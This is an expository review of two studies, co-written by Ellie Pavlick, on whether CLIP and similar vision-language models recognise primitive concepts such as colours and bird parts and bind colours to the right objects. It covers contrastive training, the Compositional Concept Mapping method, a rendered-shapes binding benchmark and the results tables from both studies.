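# Ellie Pavlick's studies of compositionality in CLIP and other vision-language models

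## The question behind the two studies and how CLIP matches images to text

Vision-language models are neural networks that learn from images paired with text. One of them is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Given a picture and a list of captions, CLIP picks the caption that fits best. If the picture shows a red cube next to a yellow sphere, the model may detect that it contains red. If the picture shows only a red cube, the model may pick "red cube" over "blue cube" and "red sphere". When both objects are present, it may also detect that the red belongs to the cube and not to the sphere. These three abilities are easy to confuse because people have all of them, but a model can have some and lack others.

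A model can correctly label a picture of a single red cube by detecting "red" and "cube" separately, without linking them, because no other pairing of a colour and a shape fits what it detected. If the picture also contains a yellow sphere, such a model detects "red", "yellow", "cube" and "sphere", and "yellow cube" fits these as well as "red cube" does. A test with one object per picture therefore cannot show whether a model links colours to objects.

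Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, co-wrote two studies of these abilities. *Do Vision-Language Pretrained Models Learn Composable Primitive Concepts?* (Yun, Bhalla and colleagues, 2022) tested whether CLIP and two similar models learn simple concepts such as colours and the parts of a bird. It found that the models' scores for these concepts were useful for classifying images but matched human descriptions poorly. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) tested whether CLIP can match each colour to its object, and found that it performed close to chance.

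Pavlick co-wrote both papers as part of a team and is first author of neither. Tian Yun wrote the earlier one with Usha Bhalla, Pavlick and Chen Sun, all at Brown. It appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023. Martha Lewis led the other while visiting a research group at Brown, working with Nihal Nayak, Peilin Yu, Jack Merullo, Qinan Yu, Stephen Bach and Pavlick, who is listed last. It came out in March 2024 in the *Findings* of EACL, a computational linguistics conference.

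Both papers borrow terms from linguistics and philosophy. Compositionality means that the parts of a whole and the way they combine determine its meaning. "Cube behind sphere" and "sphere behind cube" combine the same parts differently, so a compositional system must give them different meanings. Groundedness is the connection between meanings and the world. Lewis and colleagues require that a meaning at least partly determine what an expression refers to, for instance by determining when a sentence is true.

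A primitive concept is a simple concept that helps describe a more complex one, called a composite concept. For example, the primitives "red" and "cube" form the composite "red cube". Yun and colleagues treat these terms as relative. "Apple" is a primitive in "ripe apple", though one could break an apple down further into colour, shape and texture.

Binding means representing which attribute belongs to which object, or which object fills which place in a relation such as "behind". A representation without binding is a bag of concepts, which records the concepts present but not how they are connected. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) uses nearly the same terms, calling a model's capacity to link attributes to the correct objects "binding ability".

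### How CLIP scores a caption

CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a caption into another list of the same length. Neither encoder has access to the other's input. The two embeddings meet only at the end, when CLIP computes their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u is the image embedding, v is the text embedding, u · v is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, and ‖u‖ and ‖v‖ are their lengths. The formula gives a single score for how well the image and caption match, however detailed they are. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

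Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. To cover many subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. They first trained a network to predict the words of each caption, but it learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simpler network that predicted which words the caption contained, regardless of order. They then chose the easier task of working out which whole text goes with which image, because this made training about four times more efficient than it was with the simpler network.

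This kind of training is called contrastive, and one step of it runs as follows. CLIP takes a batch of 32,768 pairs, encodes every image and every caption, and computes the cosine similarity of each image with each caption. That gives a square table of about a billion scores, of which only the 32,768 on the diagonal belong to real pairs. For image i the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

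loss(i) = −log [ exp(s(i,i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i,j)/τ) ]

where s(i,j) is the similarity of image i to caption j, the sum runs over all captions in the batch, and τ is a number that CLIP learns along the way and that controls how much small differences in score count. The loss is near zero when the right caption far outscores the rest. CLIP computes the same quantity for each caption against all the images, averages the two, and adjusts both encoders to bring the average down. A caption's score therefore matters only in comparison with the other captions that happen to be in the batch.

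After training, CLIP can classify images without further examples. A user writes one caption per category, typically "A photo of a" followed by the label, and CLIP picks the caption most similar to the image. The best CLIP model of 2021 reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet with refined versions of such captions, without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled training examples. Lewis and colleagues use this procedure directly, with candidate captions such as "red cube" and "yellow cube". Yun and colleagues use the similarity scores themselves. They call the score between a primitive concept's text and an image a concept activation, so a picture of a bird yields one activation for each colour, shape and body part on their list.

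### Why the training rarely rewards binding

CLIP's design does not force it to ignore word order. Its text encoder is a Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and it receives the words in sequence. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) also showed that embeddings of 512 numbers, a typical size for CLIP, are enough for every image to have a higher score with its own caption than with the swapped one, for scenes with any realistic number of objects. If CLIP does not bind, its training is a more likely cause.

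In training, CLIP has to match the picture of the cube and the sphere to its caption, "a red cube and a yellow sphere", in a batch with 32,767 other captions about weddings, trucks, soup and so on. A bag of concepts is enough to pick the right one. Only a caption such as "a yellow cube and a red sphere" would reveal that the model hasn't linked each colour to its shape, and web data seldom put such a caption in the same batch. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) made this argument in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* and supported it with an experiment. They shuffled the words of the captions in two standard collections of captioned photographs, then had CLIP and other models match images to the scrambled text. Most models did only slightly worse than with the original captions. Cutting the images into strips or squares and shuffling those also made little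 difference. Contrastive training optimises this kind of matching, so a model can do well in training without using the order of words or the arrangement of a scene.

Lo puts a number on the missing reward. The proof uses a simplified loss in which each image compares its right caption with a single wrong one, and the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the right caption's lead in score. A bag of concepts gives a caption and its swapped twin the same score, so m is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Perfect binding could at best remove that loss, and only on the occasions when the wrong caption is a lookalike. Averaged over training, the whole benefit of binding is therefore at most

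(π + π′) log 2, plus a small remainder

where π is the share of wrong captions that someone has deliberately made by swapping, and π′ is the chance that a random caption happens to name the same objects and attributes. The remainder shrinks exponentially as unrelated captions become easier to reject. Lo takes both rates to be vanishingly small in web data.

If one random caption in a million were a lookalike, a rate invented here for illustration, binding would reduce the simplified loss by at most 0.0000007 per example. In CLIP's real batches, each image is compared with tens of thousands of wrong captions at once. At the same rate, about 3% of images would be compared with a lookalike, and the reduction in loss could approach 0.02. That is still small, though much larger than the simplified loss suggests, and it depends entirely on the assumed rate.

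Lo also proved that exactly reversing a scorer's bindings, so that it scores "yellow cube" above "red cube" for the red cube, raises the loss by only about π times the average lead. In this kind of training, the loss therefore differs little between right and wrong bindings, and even less between right bindings and none.

This argument about incentives does not prove that CLIP must fail. Lo notes that a model of unlimited capacity that fully minimised the loss would bind, because the reward for binding is small but real. Training CLIP with the missing lookalikes gives better evidence that they matter. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained CLIP further on photographs, adding captions with swapped nouns, adjectives or verbs and similar-looking images to each batch. They tested whether the model could tell a correct caption from one with its adjectives swapped, such as "a crouched cat beside an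 open door" and "an open cat beside a crouched door". Accuracy rose from 62% to 71%, where guessing gives 50%. The gain is moderate, and part of it may come from the model learning to reject odd phrases like "an open cat" without using the image.

### Pavlick's interest in composition and grounding

*Semantic Structure in Deep Learning* (Pavlick, 2021), a review for linguists published before either study, surveyed what was known about meaning in neural networks that learn from text alone. Pavlick judged that these models represented word meanings well but combined them badly, and described the consensus as being that they were "not compositional (or at least not compositional enough)". Pavlick thought the question was far from settled, because models that failed controlled tests of composition were doing well on hard tasks such as translation, and because researchers had not agreed on what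 would count as success. Some treated compositionality as a property of a model's internal representations, others as a property of its behaviour, and many studies mixed the two without saying so.

The review left out grounding almost entirely. Models trained on images and text existed, including CLIP, which Pavlick cited, but nobody had given them the semantic tests that text models had undergone. Pavlick called work in this direction a priority, and the two studies of vision-language models are examples of it.

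The review is in some tension with the later test on cubes and spheres. Pavlick had warned against reading too much into failures on idealised data, partly because researchers often trained the failing models from scratch on toy tasks, and partly because human judgements are less systematic than theory assumes. The coloured shapes that Lewis and colleagues used are idealised. But CLIP had already been trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and people are unlikely to disagree about which of two objects is red, so the warning seems to apply less strongly here than usual.

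*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) is a more direct forerunner. Its pass-or-fail tests are based on criteria from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that thought has a symbolic structure. Charles Lovering and Pavlick drew 18 classes of figures with invented names such as "dax" and "blick". Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and a clean or fuzzy outline. They ran the tests on five image encoders, two of them from CLIP.

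Classifiers built on the encoders named the figures correctly about 98% of the time, including in pairs of images that differed in a single attribute, which Lovering and Pavlick took as evidence of grounding. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the frozen embeddings, could learn to detect "vertical" in some classes and then detect it in classes it wasn't trained on. In the hardest version of this test, accuracy was around 75%, compared with 33% or 50% for guessing. Erasing the layout from an embedding mostly left shape and outline intact, so the attributes were fairly separable.

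After Lovering and Pavlick erased the layout from the embeddings, a classifier that relies on layout to name a figure should have had to guess which layout it was seeing. Instead, in all five encoders, it still distinguished layouts far above chance. Lovering and Pavlick could not tell whether the classifier used a different part of the embedding from the one the probe had found, or whether the erasing tool, which removed only the most prominent linear trace of a concept, had missed something.

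They also acknowledged that their tests covered only simple conjunctions, such as oval and horizontal and smooth, and not structures in which it matters which part fills which role. An encoder with no binding could pass these tests, just as it could recognise a single red cube. Lewis and colleagues designed their two-object pictures to detect this lack of binding.

The two papers use different standards for grounding. Lovering and Pavlick test whether a model's labels follow the visible features that an idealised person would use. Lewis and colleagues have in mind the fuller notion from linguistics, in which meanings help to determine reference and truth. They caution that grounded meanings "should not be taken for granted" in a model trained on images, though people often assume that only text-only models might lack them. CLIP has seen many red things, but researchers still have to test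 whether its representation of "red cube" picks out the red cube in a given picture.

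## Do the models recognise simple concepts such as colours and parts?

Yun and colleagues tested indirectly whether CLIP recognises concepts such as red. They checked whether a simple classifier could learn from a model's scores which concepts make up a red apple or a red-winged blackbird. They decided against a direct test, which would count how often the model's score for "red" matched the labels on pictures, because few datasets label everything in a picture. A photograph labelled "red apple" may also show something ripe and round, and a direct test would count the model's detection of either quality as an error.

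### How Compositional Concept Mapping works

The researchers' method, Compositional Concept Mapping, starts by recording an image's concept activations, using prompts such as "this is ripe" or "a photo of bird whose bill shape is needle". With N concepts, this gives a vector e = [e₁, …, e_N]. This step requires no extra training of the vision-language model.

They then train a linear classifier, called a composition model, to predict the composite concept from these activations alone. For each composite concept q it computes

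score(q) = w·e = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w_N e_N

with a separate set of weights w for each q, and picks the q with the highest score. An ideal composition model for "red apple" has positive weights on "red" and "apple" and zero on everything else, so its weights amount to a definition.

The three models they tested relate images to text at different stages. CLIP compares the finished embeddings of the image and the text. ViLT processes words and pieces of the image together from the start, while ALBEF encodes image and text separately and then merges the encodings in a further network. For ViLT and ALBEF, the activation is the model's estimate of whether the text matches the image.

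One dataset, MIT-States, has 53,000 photographs, each labelled with one of 115 attributes and one of 245 objects, such as "ripe apple". The composition model trains on 1,262 of these pairs and then chooses among 1,962, including pairs that were not in its training data. The other dataset, CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 categories, such as wing colour and bill shape. Its annotations were inconsistent, so Yun and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, which gave every photograph of a species the same "true" attributes.

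They defined two measures. Usefulness is the composition model's accuracy when it both trains on the vision-language model's activations and receives them in the test. Interpretability compares this composition model with a reference model trained on true concepts, coded as 1 for present and 0 for absent. Both receive true concepts in the test, and the measure is the gap between them:

Δ = accuracy of the reference model − accuracy of the model trained on activations

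A small Δ means that the classifier learned roughly the right definitions from the activations. Yun and colleagues illustrate the opposite case with a hypothetical photograph of a red-winged blackbird against green leaves. The vision-language model mistakes the background colour for the wing colour, so "green" gets a high activation. The classifier learns a weight of 0.5 on "green" for this species and names the bird correctly, but for the wrong reason. When the researchers replace the activations with the true concepts, "green" becomes 0 and no longer contributes, so the classifier picks the wrong species.

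### Useful scores with the wrong definitions

On MIT-States, a classifier trained on 1,262 pairs tends to favour those pairs. To correct for this, the researchers add a constant to the scores of all unseen pairs and raise it step by step, which increases accuracy on unseen pairs and lowers it on seen ones. Plotting the two accuracies against each other gives a curve, and the reported result is the area under it (AUC) as a percentage. A perfect model gets 100, but moderate accuracies give a low score because the AUC cannot exceed the product of the best seen and unseen accuracies. For CLIP, these were 34.0% and 27.9%, so its AUC could not have exceeded about 9.5 even if it had reached both at once.

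CLIP's actual AUC was 6.9, compared with 5.5 when it matched images to full names such as "ripe apple" and 5.1 for the best earlier method in the comparison. The activations were therefore useful by the standards of the task. The table shows how each composition model did with activations and with true concepts.

| Composition model trained on | MIT-States, activations (AUC) | MIT-States, true concepts (AUC) | CUB, activations (%) | CUB, true concepts (%) |
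|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's activations | 6.9 | 30.0 | 52.6 | 8.0 |
| ViLT's activations | 3.8 | 4.1 | 40.1 | 9.2 |
| ALBEF's activations | 5.8 | 37.9 | 44.6 | 7.6 |
| True concepts (reference) | – | 99.9 | – | 98.0 |

The reference model is nearly perfect on both datasets, so a linear classifier can learn the right definitions. CLIP's Δ is 69.9 on MIT-States and 90.0 on CUB.

Yun and colleagues also looked at the weights themselves. On MIT-States, the largest weights for CLIP matched the right object 68.5% of the time but the right attribute only 34.3% of the time. *SuperCLIP* found a similar preference for objects in 2025. On a standard set of everyday photographs, the twenty words with the highest CLIP scores were almost all names of objects. On CUB, Yun and colleagues found that 37.6% of the top weights fell on true attributes, and no species had all its attributes right. This last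 test is strict, since even a classifier that got each of 28 attributes right 90% of the time, independently, would get all 28 right for only about 5% of species.

If the definitions are wrong, something else must make the activations useful. To find out what, Yun and colleagues replaced the 360 concept prompts for MIT-States with 360 random directions. The AUC fell only from 6.9 to 6.2, and using CLIP's image embedding directly gave 7.0. An embedding has 512 numbers, and 360 random measurements of it preserve most of the information, which a trained classifier can use. Good classification is therefore very weak evidence that the score called "ripe" measures ripeness. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) reports the same problem on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, where ordinary classifiers built on CLIP's scores gained accuracy from random concepts.

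### Does a large gap mean that the concepts are missing?

Yun and colleagues conclude that the models do not learn interpretable primitive concepts. Δ is less direct evidence for this than it seems, because it tests a classifier trained on the activations rather than the activations themselves.

The paper includes an example, which its reviewers suggested, of how two models can get the same Δ when one scores colours more accurately. Model A gives red birds a score of 1 for "red" and 0 for "black". Model B gives them 0.8 and 0.2, and does the reverse for black birds. Classifiers trained on either model could learn the same weights and get the same Δ. Since Δ does not reflect B's weakness here, the example does not explain why CLIP's gap is so large.

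The change of inputs might put the classifier at a disadvantage, because it trains on CLIP's scores, which differ by only a few hundredths, and then receives zeros and ones. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the eight highest scores for an orange bird range from 0.246 to 0.292. If the score for "black" varies more than the score for "needle-shaped bill", the classifier learns unequal weights to compensate, and these weights are wrong for zeros and ones. The change would do little harm if every concept's scores varied by the same amount. The reference model doesn't have this problem, since it trained on zeros and ones.

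In another test, Yun and colleagues set the true concepts to 1 and left all the others at CLIP's own values. Accuracy on CUB rose from 8.0% to 32.9%. They take this as evidence that the classifier relies on irrelevant concepts, such as the green background. Accuracy may also have improved because most of the classifier's inputs were back in the range it had trained on.

Correlated attributes cause another difficulty. In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026), Gare, Shi and colleagues found that objects with a high CLIP score for "ripe" also tend to have a high score for "red", and *CHOQOLATE* (2026) likewise describes groups of related concepts whose scores rise together. Suppose that a classifier for "ripe apple" divides its weight equally between "ripe" and "red". This does no harm when the classifier receives CLIP's activations. But MIT-States gives each photograph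 a single attribute, so the "true" input for a ripe apple has "red" at 0 even if the apple is red. Half of the weight then contributes nothing, and Δ grows because CLIP correctly detected a colour that nobody had labelled. The test therefore reintroduces the incomplete labels that Yun and colleagues wanted to avoid.

True concepts also have opposite effects on the two datasets, raising CLIP's result on MIT-States from 6.9 to 30.0 and lowering it on CUB from 52.6% to 8.0%. On MIT-States, then, the classifier had learned a good deal about which concepts matter, and the noisy activations were lowering its result. Yun and colleagues attribute the contrast to complexity, since a pair has two primitives and a bird has many. That seems at least partly right, because small errors in the weights add up across dozens of attributes, many of them shared between species. It also means that a Δ of 69.9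 on MIT-States does not show a near-total absence of concepts.

Finally, Δ is unstable. With seven other prompt wordings, CLIP's average result on MIT-States with true concepts was 39.9 instead of 30.0, and combining all seven raised it to 47.7, while usefulness barely changed. A larger version of CLIP was more useful (8.0) but reached only 8.2 with true concepts. The larger model may represent simple concepts worse, but it seems at least as likely that Δ partly measures something else. Even so, Δ shows that nobody should read these classifiers' weights as explanations of how to recognise a bird.

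### A reply with a different list of concepts

Two of the original researchers, Tian Yun and Chen Sun, later came to a more favourable view. In *Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Learn Discoverable Visual Concepts*, Zang, Yun and colleagues (2024) argued that earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions because of how they chose and worded their concepts.

Some studies had overestimated CLIP's ability to recognise concepts because their prompts included the category name, as in "California Gull, which has yellow legs". On CUB, such prompts gave 63.5% accuracy. Accuracy was still 62.1% when the descriptions were replaced with random ones, but only 5.3% when the species names were removed. Gare and colleagues later found a similar drop on ImageNet, from 59.5% to 15.5% without the names. The first study by Yun and colleagues had left the names out of its concept prompts, but Zang and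 colleagues thought that it had underestimated CLIP. Bird experts had written its attributes, and phrases like "crested head pattern" may be poor prompts for a model trained on web captions.

The researchers built a new list of visual concepts. They extracted objects from three million image captions, prompted a large language model for visual features of each object, and kept the features for which CLIP's scores agreed with the language model's answers about whether the feature applied. They also switched to a larger CLIP model, standardised its activations, and used the language model to determine which concepts were true of each category. Then, without using correct labels, they fine-tuned CLIP's last layer so that its concept scores, combined according to the language model's definitions, would predict the category CLIP had already assigned to each image.

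Accuracy on CUB with the true concepts as input rose from 25.5% before the fine-tuning to 44.6% after. Human annotators also judged whether the concepts that most influenced a correct classification described the image. On ImageNet, 44.0% of these concepts did before the fine-tuning and 65.7% did after.

This qualifies the first result but doesn't overturn it. The 25.5% is the fairer figure to compare with the earlier 8.0%, because it comes from CLIP as OpenAI trained it. But the list, the model, the scaling and the source of the "true" concepts all changed at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one change. The fine-tuned figure is partly circular, since the same language model supplied both the definitions used in training and the "true" concepts used in the test. Choosing concepts that CLIP already scores well shows only that such concepts exist, not that CLIP recognises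 the colours and parts people would choose.

Usha Bhalla, another author of the first study, worked with Oesterling and colleagues on *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024), which rewrote each image embedding as a weighted sum of roughly 5 to 20 words and short phrases from a vocabulary of 15,000. These descriptions preserved much of CLIP's ability to classify images without further training, and worked far better than those built from random vocabularies of the same size. In photographs of celebrities, deleting the words for glasses lowered accuracy at detecting glasses from 88% to 69%, but accuracy on gender only from 97% to 96%. So at least some words carry their own meaning. But the sums often resembled the original embeddings no more closely than sums of random vectors did. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the embeddings also hold a lot of information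 that has no verbal meaning.

The text prompts may also be part of the problem. Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, represented each concept without text, by averaging CLIP's embeddings of pictures that contain it. Scores for simple concepts, computed from these averages, predicted combinations such as "red sphere" almost perfectly in pictures of single rendered objects, and fairly well for the colours and sizes of birds (0.81 out of 1, against 0.45 for random vectors).

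### Checking the scores against labels

Since 2024, several groups have run the direct test that Yun and colleagues avoided. Selvaraj and colleagues compared CLIP's scores with the expert labels for all 312 CUB attributes. Concept accuracy was 24%, while a classifier built on the same scores named 76% of the birds correctly. On animal photographs with fewer and easier concepts, concept accuracy was between 49% and 59%. When they trained a small added layer on labels for nine images per species, concept accuracy on CUB rose to 64%, so the image encoder must contain much of the information that the text prompts fail to extract.

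Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with 112 CUB attributes in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* CLIP's labels had a precision of 0.53 (the share of its detections that were right) and a recall of 0.58 (the share of true attributes that it detected). Grounding DINO, a model that locates described objects in images, reached 0.97 and 0.90 with the same vocabulary. This weakens the complaint that the experts' attributes are unsuitable as prompts for vision-language models in general. On simple rendered shapes, CLIP's precision and recall were only about 0.3, but one classifier trained on its concept scores detected whether a picture contained a red pill-shaped object almost as well as a classifier trained on expert labels.

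CLIP's score for a part may not depend on whether the part is visible. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) compared photographs of the same kind of bird with and without a part visible. CLIP's average score for the part was 15.58 when it was visible and 15.61 when it was not. For birds of another species that lacks the part, the average was 12.73. The score seems to depend more on the kind of bird, and the parts such birds usually have, than on what the photograph shows. This also casts doubt on the "true" attributes in the first study, which describe the species rather than the individual photograph.

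Some evidence suggests that CLIP does recognise simple concepts. Gare and colleagues chose attributes by scoring them against images instead of asking a language model to describe the category. With a large pool of attributes and 16 images per category, attributes alone identified 45.5% of ImageNet photographs among 1,000 categories. That is impressive, but the random-direction result applies here too, since "dotted" can help to identify strawberries whether or not its score measures dots. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) offers more direct support. It mapped which regions of a rendered scene contributed to CLIP's score for a word. The maps highlighted the right objects well for colour words, but less reliably for words describing shapes and materials.

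CLIP does well on the colours of rendered objects but badly on the colours of birds. Selvaraj and colleagues noticed that it tends to attribute a bird's main colour to its whole body. The orange bird, for example, had high scores for an orange bill, tail, throat and wing, whatever the actual colour of each. *RA-ClipScore* (2026) suggests that this happens because contrastive training favours an image's dominant attributes and because a single embedding for the whole image preserves little about particular regions. CLIP could have both problems and still be good at recognising orange. Many of CUB's supposedly primitive concepts, such as "black wing", combine a colour with a part, so a model could detect both black and a wing but fail to link them.

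## Does CLIP know which colour belongs to which object?

Photographs of birds are a poor test of whether CLIP links "black" to the wing, because a bird has many parts and some may be out of view. MIT-States and similar datasets label only one object per photograph, so they can't test binding. Some harder tests use captions with swapped words, but a model can often reject these without the image. Lewis and colleagues point out that one can prefer "a horse eating the grass" to "the grass eating a horse" without seeing a picture.

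Pavlick and her colleagues built a new benchmark from rendered shapes to avoid both problems. A yellow cube is as plausible as a red one, so a model can tell which caption is right only from the image.

### Three sets of pictures

The scenes contain cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours, which makes 24 colour-shape pairs. The researchers trained the models on fourteen pairs. They used two more, brown cube and green cylinder, for validation, keeping each model from the point in training when it did best on these two. The remaining eight pairs (green, purple, red and cyan cubes, and blue, grey, yellow and brown cylinders) appear only in the final test. Every colour and every shape occurs somewhere in training, so a model that learned "red" from spheres and "cube" from yellow cubes could in principle recognise a red cube.

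Each picture comes with five captions, one of them right, so random guessing gives 20%. In the one-object set, the four distractors are other pairs drawn at random. The two-object set shows objects that differ in both colour and shape, but each caption names only one object. For a red cube beside a yellow sphere, the captions might be these:

| Caption | Is the colour in the picture? | Is the shape in the picture? | Is the caption right? |
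|---|---|---|---|
| red cube | yes | yes | yes |
| yellow cube | yes | yes | no |
| red sphere | yes | yes | no |
| blue sphere | no | yes | no |
| red cylinder | yes | no | no |

"Yellow sphere" is not on the list because it would also be right. It gets its own list, again with "yellow cube" and "red sphere" as distractors.

The relational set uses captions such as "cube behind cylinder", with the relations left, right, front and behind. One distractor swaps the objects ("cylinder behind cube"), another reverses the relation ("cube in front of cylinder"), and two replace one of the objects with a shape that isn't in the image. Of the 24 possible captions, 20 are for training. The final test uses a single arrangement, a cylinder in front of a cube, or equally, a cube behind a cylinder.

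### Models that combine words by explicit rules

Lewis and colleagues tested CLIP in three forms. Frozen CLIP is the model as OpenAI released it. Fine-tuned CLIP was trained further on the benchmark's training pictures, which adjusted all 429 million parameters of both encoders. Compositional soft prompting adjusts only the text encoder's input vectors for the eleven colour and shape words, 8,448 numbers in all.

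Five more models keep CLIP's image embeddings but replace its text encoder with an explicit rule for building a phrase vector from word vectors. The rules come from compositional distributional semantics, a field that tries to combine word vectors the way grammar combines words. In the table, a is the vector for a colour and n is the vector for a shape, while s, R and o stand for the subject, relation and object of a phrase like "cube behind cylinder".

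| Rule | Colour and shape | Relation | Does order matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | a + n | s + R + o | no |
| Pointwise multiplication | a ⊙ n | s ⊙ R ⊙ o | no |
| Circular convolution | a ⊛ n | s ⊛ R ⊛ o | no |
| Type-logical | A · n | s ⊙ (R · o) | yes |
| Role-filler | a ⊛ r_a + n ⊛ r_n | s ⊛ r_s + R ⊛ r_R + o ⊛ r_o | yes |

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. Circular convolution mixes every entry of one vector with every entry of the other:

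(a ⊛ n)ᵢ = Σⱼ aⱼ nᵢ₋ⱼ

where the index i − j wraps around at the end of the vector. The type-logical model treats an adjective as a function, so "red" is a matrix A that turns the vector for "cube" into the vector for "red cube". Its relations are matrices too. The role-filler model learns a vector for each grammatical role (r_a for adjectives, r_s for subjects and so on), attaches each word to its role by convolution, and adds up the results. "Cube behind sphere" and "sphere behind cube" then differ, because "cube" is attached to the subject role in one and to the object role in the other.

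### Results on new combinations

The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Held-out" refers to the combinations in the final test. The last two rows are for BLIP, a 2022 vision-language model that also learns to write captions. Lewis and colleagues tested two sizes of BLIP without further training.

| Model | One object, held-out | Two objects, training | Two objects, held-out | Relations, training | Relations, held-out |
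|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP | 92.39 | 27.02 | 31.40 | 26.80 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 78.54 | 86.91 | 0.25 | 49.59 | 0.00 |
| Soft prompting | 88.74 | 37.59 | 11.15 | 30.40 | 0.03 |
| Addition | 85.16 | 32.46 | 21.37 | 25.41 | 25.47 |
| Multiplication | 5.38 | 86.65 | 0.13 | 25.67 | 25.78 |
| Convolution | 4.11 | 46.26 | 0.28 | 24.83 | 24.95 |
| Type-logical | 0.92 | 99.41 | 0.08 | 67.19 | 0.00 |
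| Role-filler | 80.64 | 25.23 | 20.36 | 25.18 | 22.78 |
| BLIP, base | 87.82 | 27.79 | 27.96 | 17.54 | 0.00 |
| BLIP, large | 97.46 | 22.66 | 40.61 | 22.35 | 40.34 |

Frozen CLIP recognises single objects well but does badly with two. Fine-tuning doesn't help with new pairs. The fine-tuned model chose the right caption for 86.91% of the training pictures but only 0.25% of the held-out ones, far below random guessing. A model that just couldn't match colours to objects would guess and get some right, so this one must have learned to avoid the right answers.

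The near-zero scores are probably a product of the training method. When a training picture shows a yellow cube and a red sphere, "red cube" is one of the wrong captions, and the model never sees it as a right answer. The final test might then show a red cube beside a yellow cylinder, with the wrong captions "yellow cube" and "red cylinder", both of which were right answers in training. Pearson, Wray and colleagues (2025) gave this explanation in *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, a follow-up in which Lewis took part, and fine-tuned CLIP without wrong captions. This only brought CLIP back to about the level of guessing. On a version of the benchmark with cones added, its accuracy on held-out pairs was 23%, where guessing gives 20%. Trained versions of CLIP are commonly less accurate on unseen pairs, and *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks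 Suggest*, by Peng, Uselis and colleagues, found a drop in all nine that they tested.

Lewis and colleagues also tried to correct for the bias by lowering the scores of captions the model had seen as right answers. This raised soft prompting from 88.74% to 96.31% on single objects, above frozen CLIP, but brought no similar gain on two objects. The two-object result is weak evidence, though, because they had to tune the correction on the validation pairs. The swapped captions for those pairs are "brown cylinder" and "green cube", which are both held-out pairs, so the correction doesn't affect them.

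Among the rule-based models, the type-logical model and multiplication can learn the two-object training pictures but transfer almost nothing to new pairs. Addition and role-filler cannot learn even the training pictures because of their formulas. Under addition, a caption's score is roughly a score for its colour plus a score for its shape. For the picture of the red cube and yellow sphere, "red cube" scores higher than "yellow cube" only if red scores higher than yellow, while "yellow sphere" scores higher than "red sphere" only if yellow scores higher than red. Both can't be true of the same picture, so apart from small effects of the vectors' lengths, the model can be right about at most one of the two objects, however long it trains.

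The role-filler model has the same limit, because it also adds a colour term to a shape term. Lewis and colleagues were surprised that it did no better than chance on relations, where it does represent order, and suspected that it had too few adjustable parameters. A simpler explanation is that the model adds its terms. For "cylinder in front of cube" to score higher than its swapped version, cylinder as subject and cube as object must together score higher than cube as subject and cylinder as object. For "cube behind cylinder", which is true of the same picture, they must score lower, so the model cannot get both right.

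A December 2022 preprint by four of the seven authors reported better results for the rule-based models. Some of these models learned the training relations perfectly, though none generalised to new relations. In the published version, the best rule-based model reached only 67% in training.

### What a bag of concepts would score

A bag of concepts for the red cube and yellow sphere rules out "blue sphere" and "red cylinder", but the other three captions fit equally well. Guessing among those three gives 33% accuracy, with errors split evenly between the wrong colour ("yellow cube") and the wrong shape ("red sphere"). Frozen CLIP scored 31.40%. Of its errors, 53% had only the colour wrong, 45% had only the shape wrong and 1.5% had both wrong. These results are close to what a bag of concepts would produce. They also show that CLIP does much more than guess at random, since it almost never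 picks a caption unrelated to the scene.

For relations, a model that detects both shapes but ignores word order would be right 25% of the time. Any picture that shows a cube behind a cylinder also shows a cylinder in front of a cube, so "behind" and "in front" fit equally well and the model picks each half the time. If it picks the wrong one, it chooses the caption with the reversed relation. If it picks the right one, it can't tell "cube behind cylinder" from "cylinder behind cube", so it swaps the objects half the time. Overall, it reverses the relation in 50% of cases and swaps the objects in 25%. The three rules that ignore order scored between 24.95% and 25.78% on held-out relations, with almost exactly two reversed relations for every swap.

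Guessing does not explain frozen CLIP's score of 7.17% on the two validation pairs, however. Every validation picture seems to show the same scene, a brown cube and a green cylinder, since no other validation pairs exist. Suppose that CLIP scores a caption roughly by adding up scores for its words, and that "green" and "cube" score higher than "brown" and "cylinder". CLIP then picks "green cube" whichever object the right caption names, and its accuracy is 0%. If "brown" and "cube" score higher instead, CLIP is right about the cube and wrong about the cylinder, and its accuracy is 50%. A bag-of-concepts model with fixed word scores can thus get anywhere from 0% to 50% on a single scene, and should average about 25% over many. Frozen CLIP's 27.02% on the more varied training pictures fits this well.

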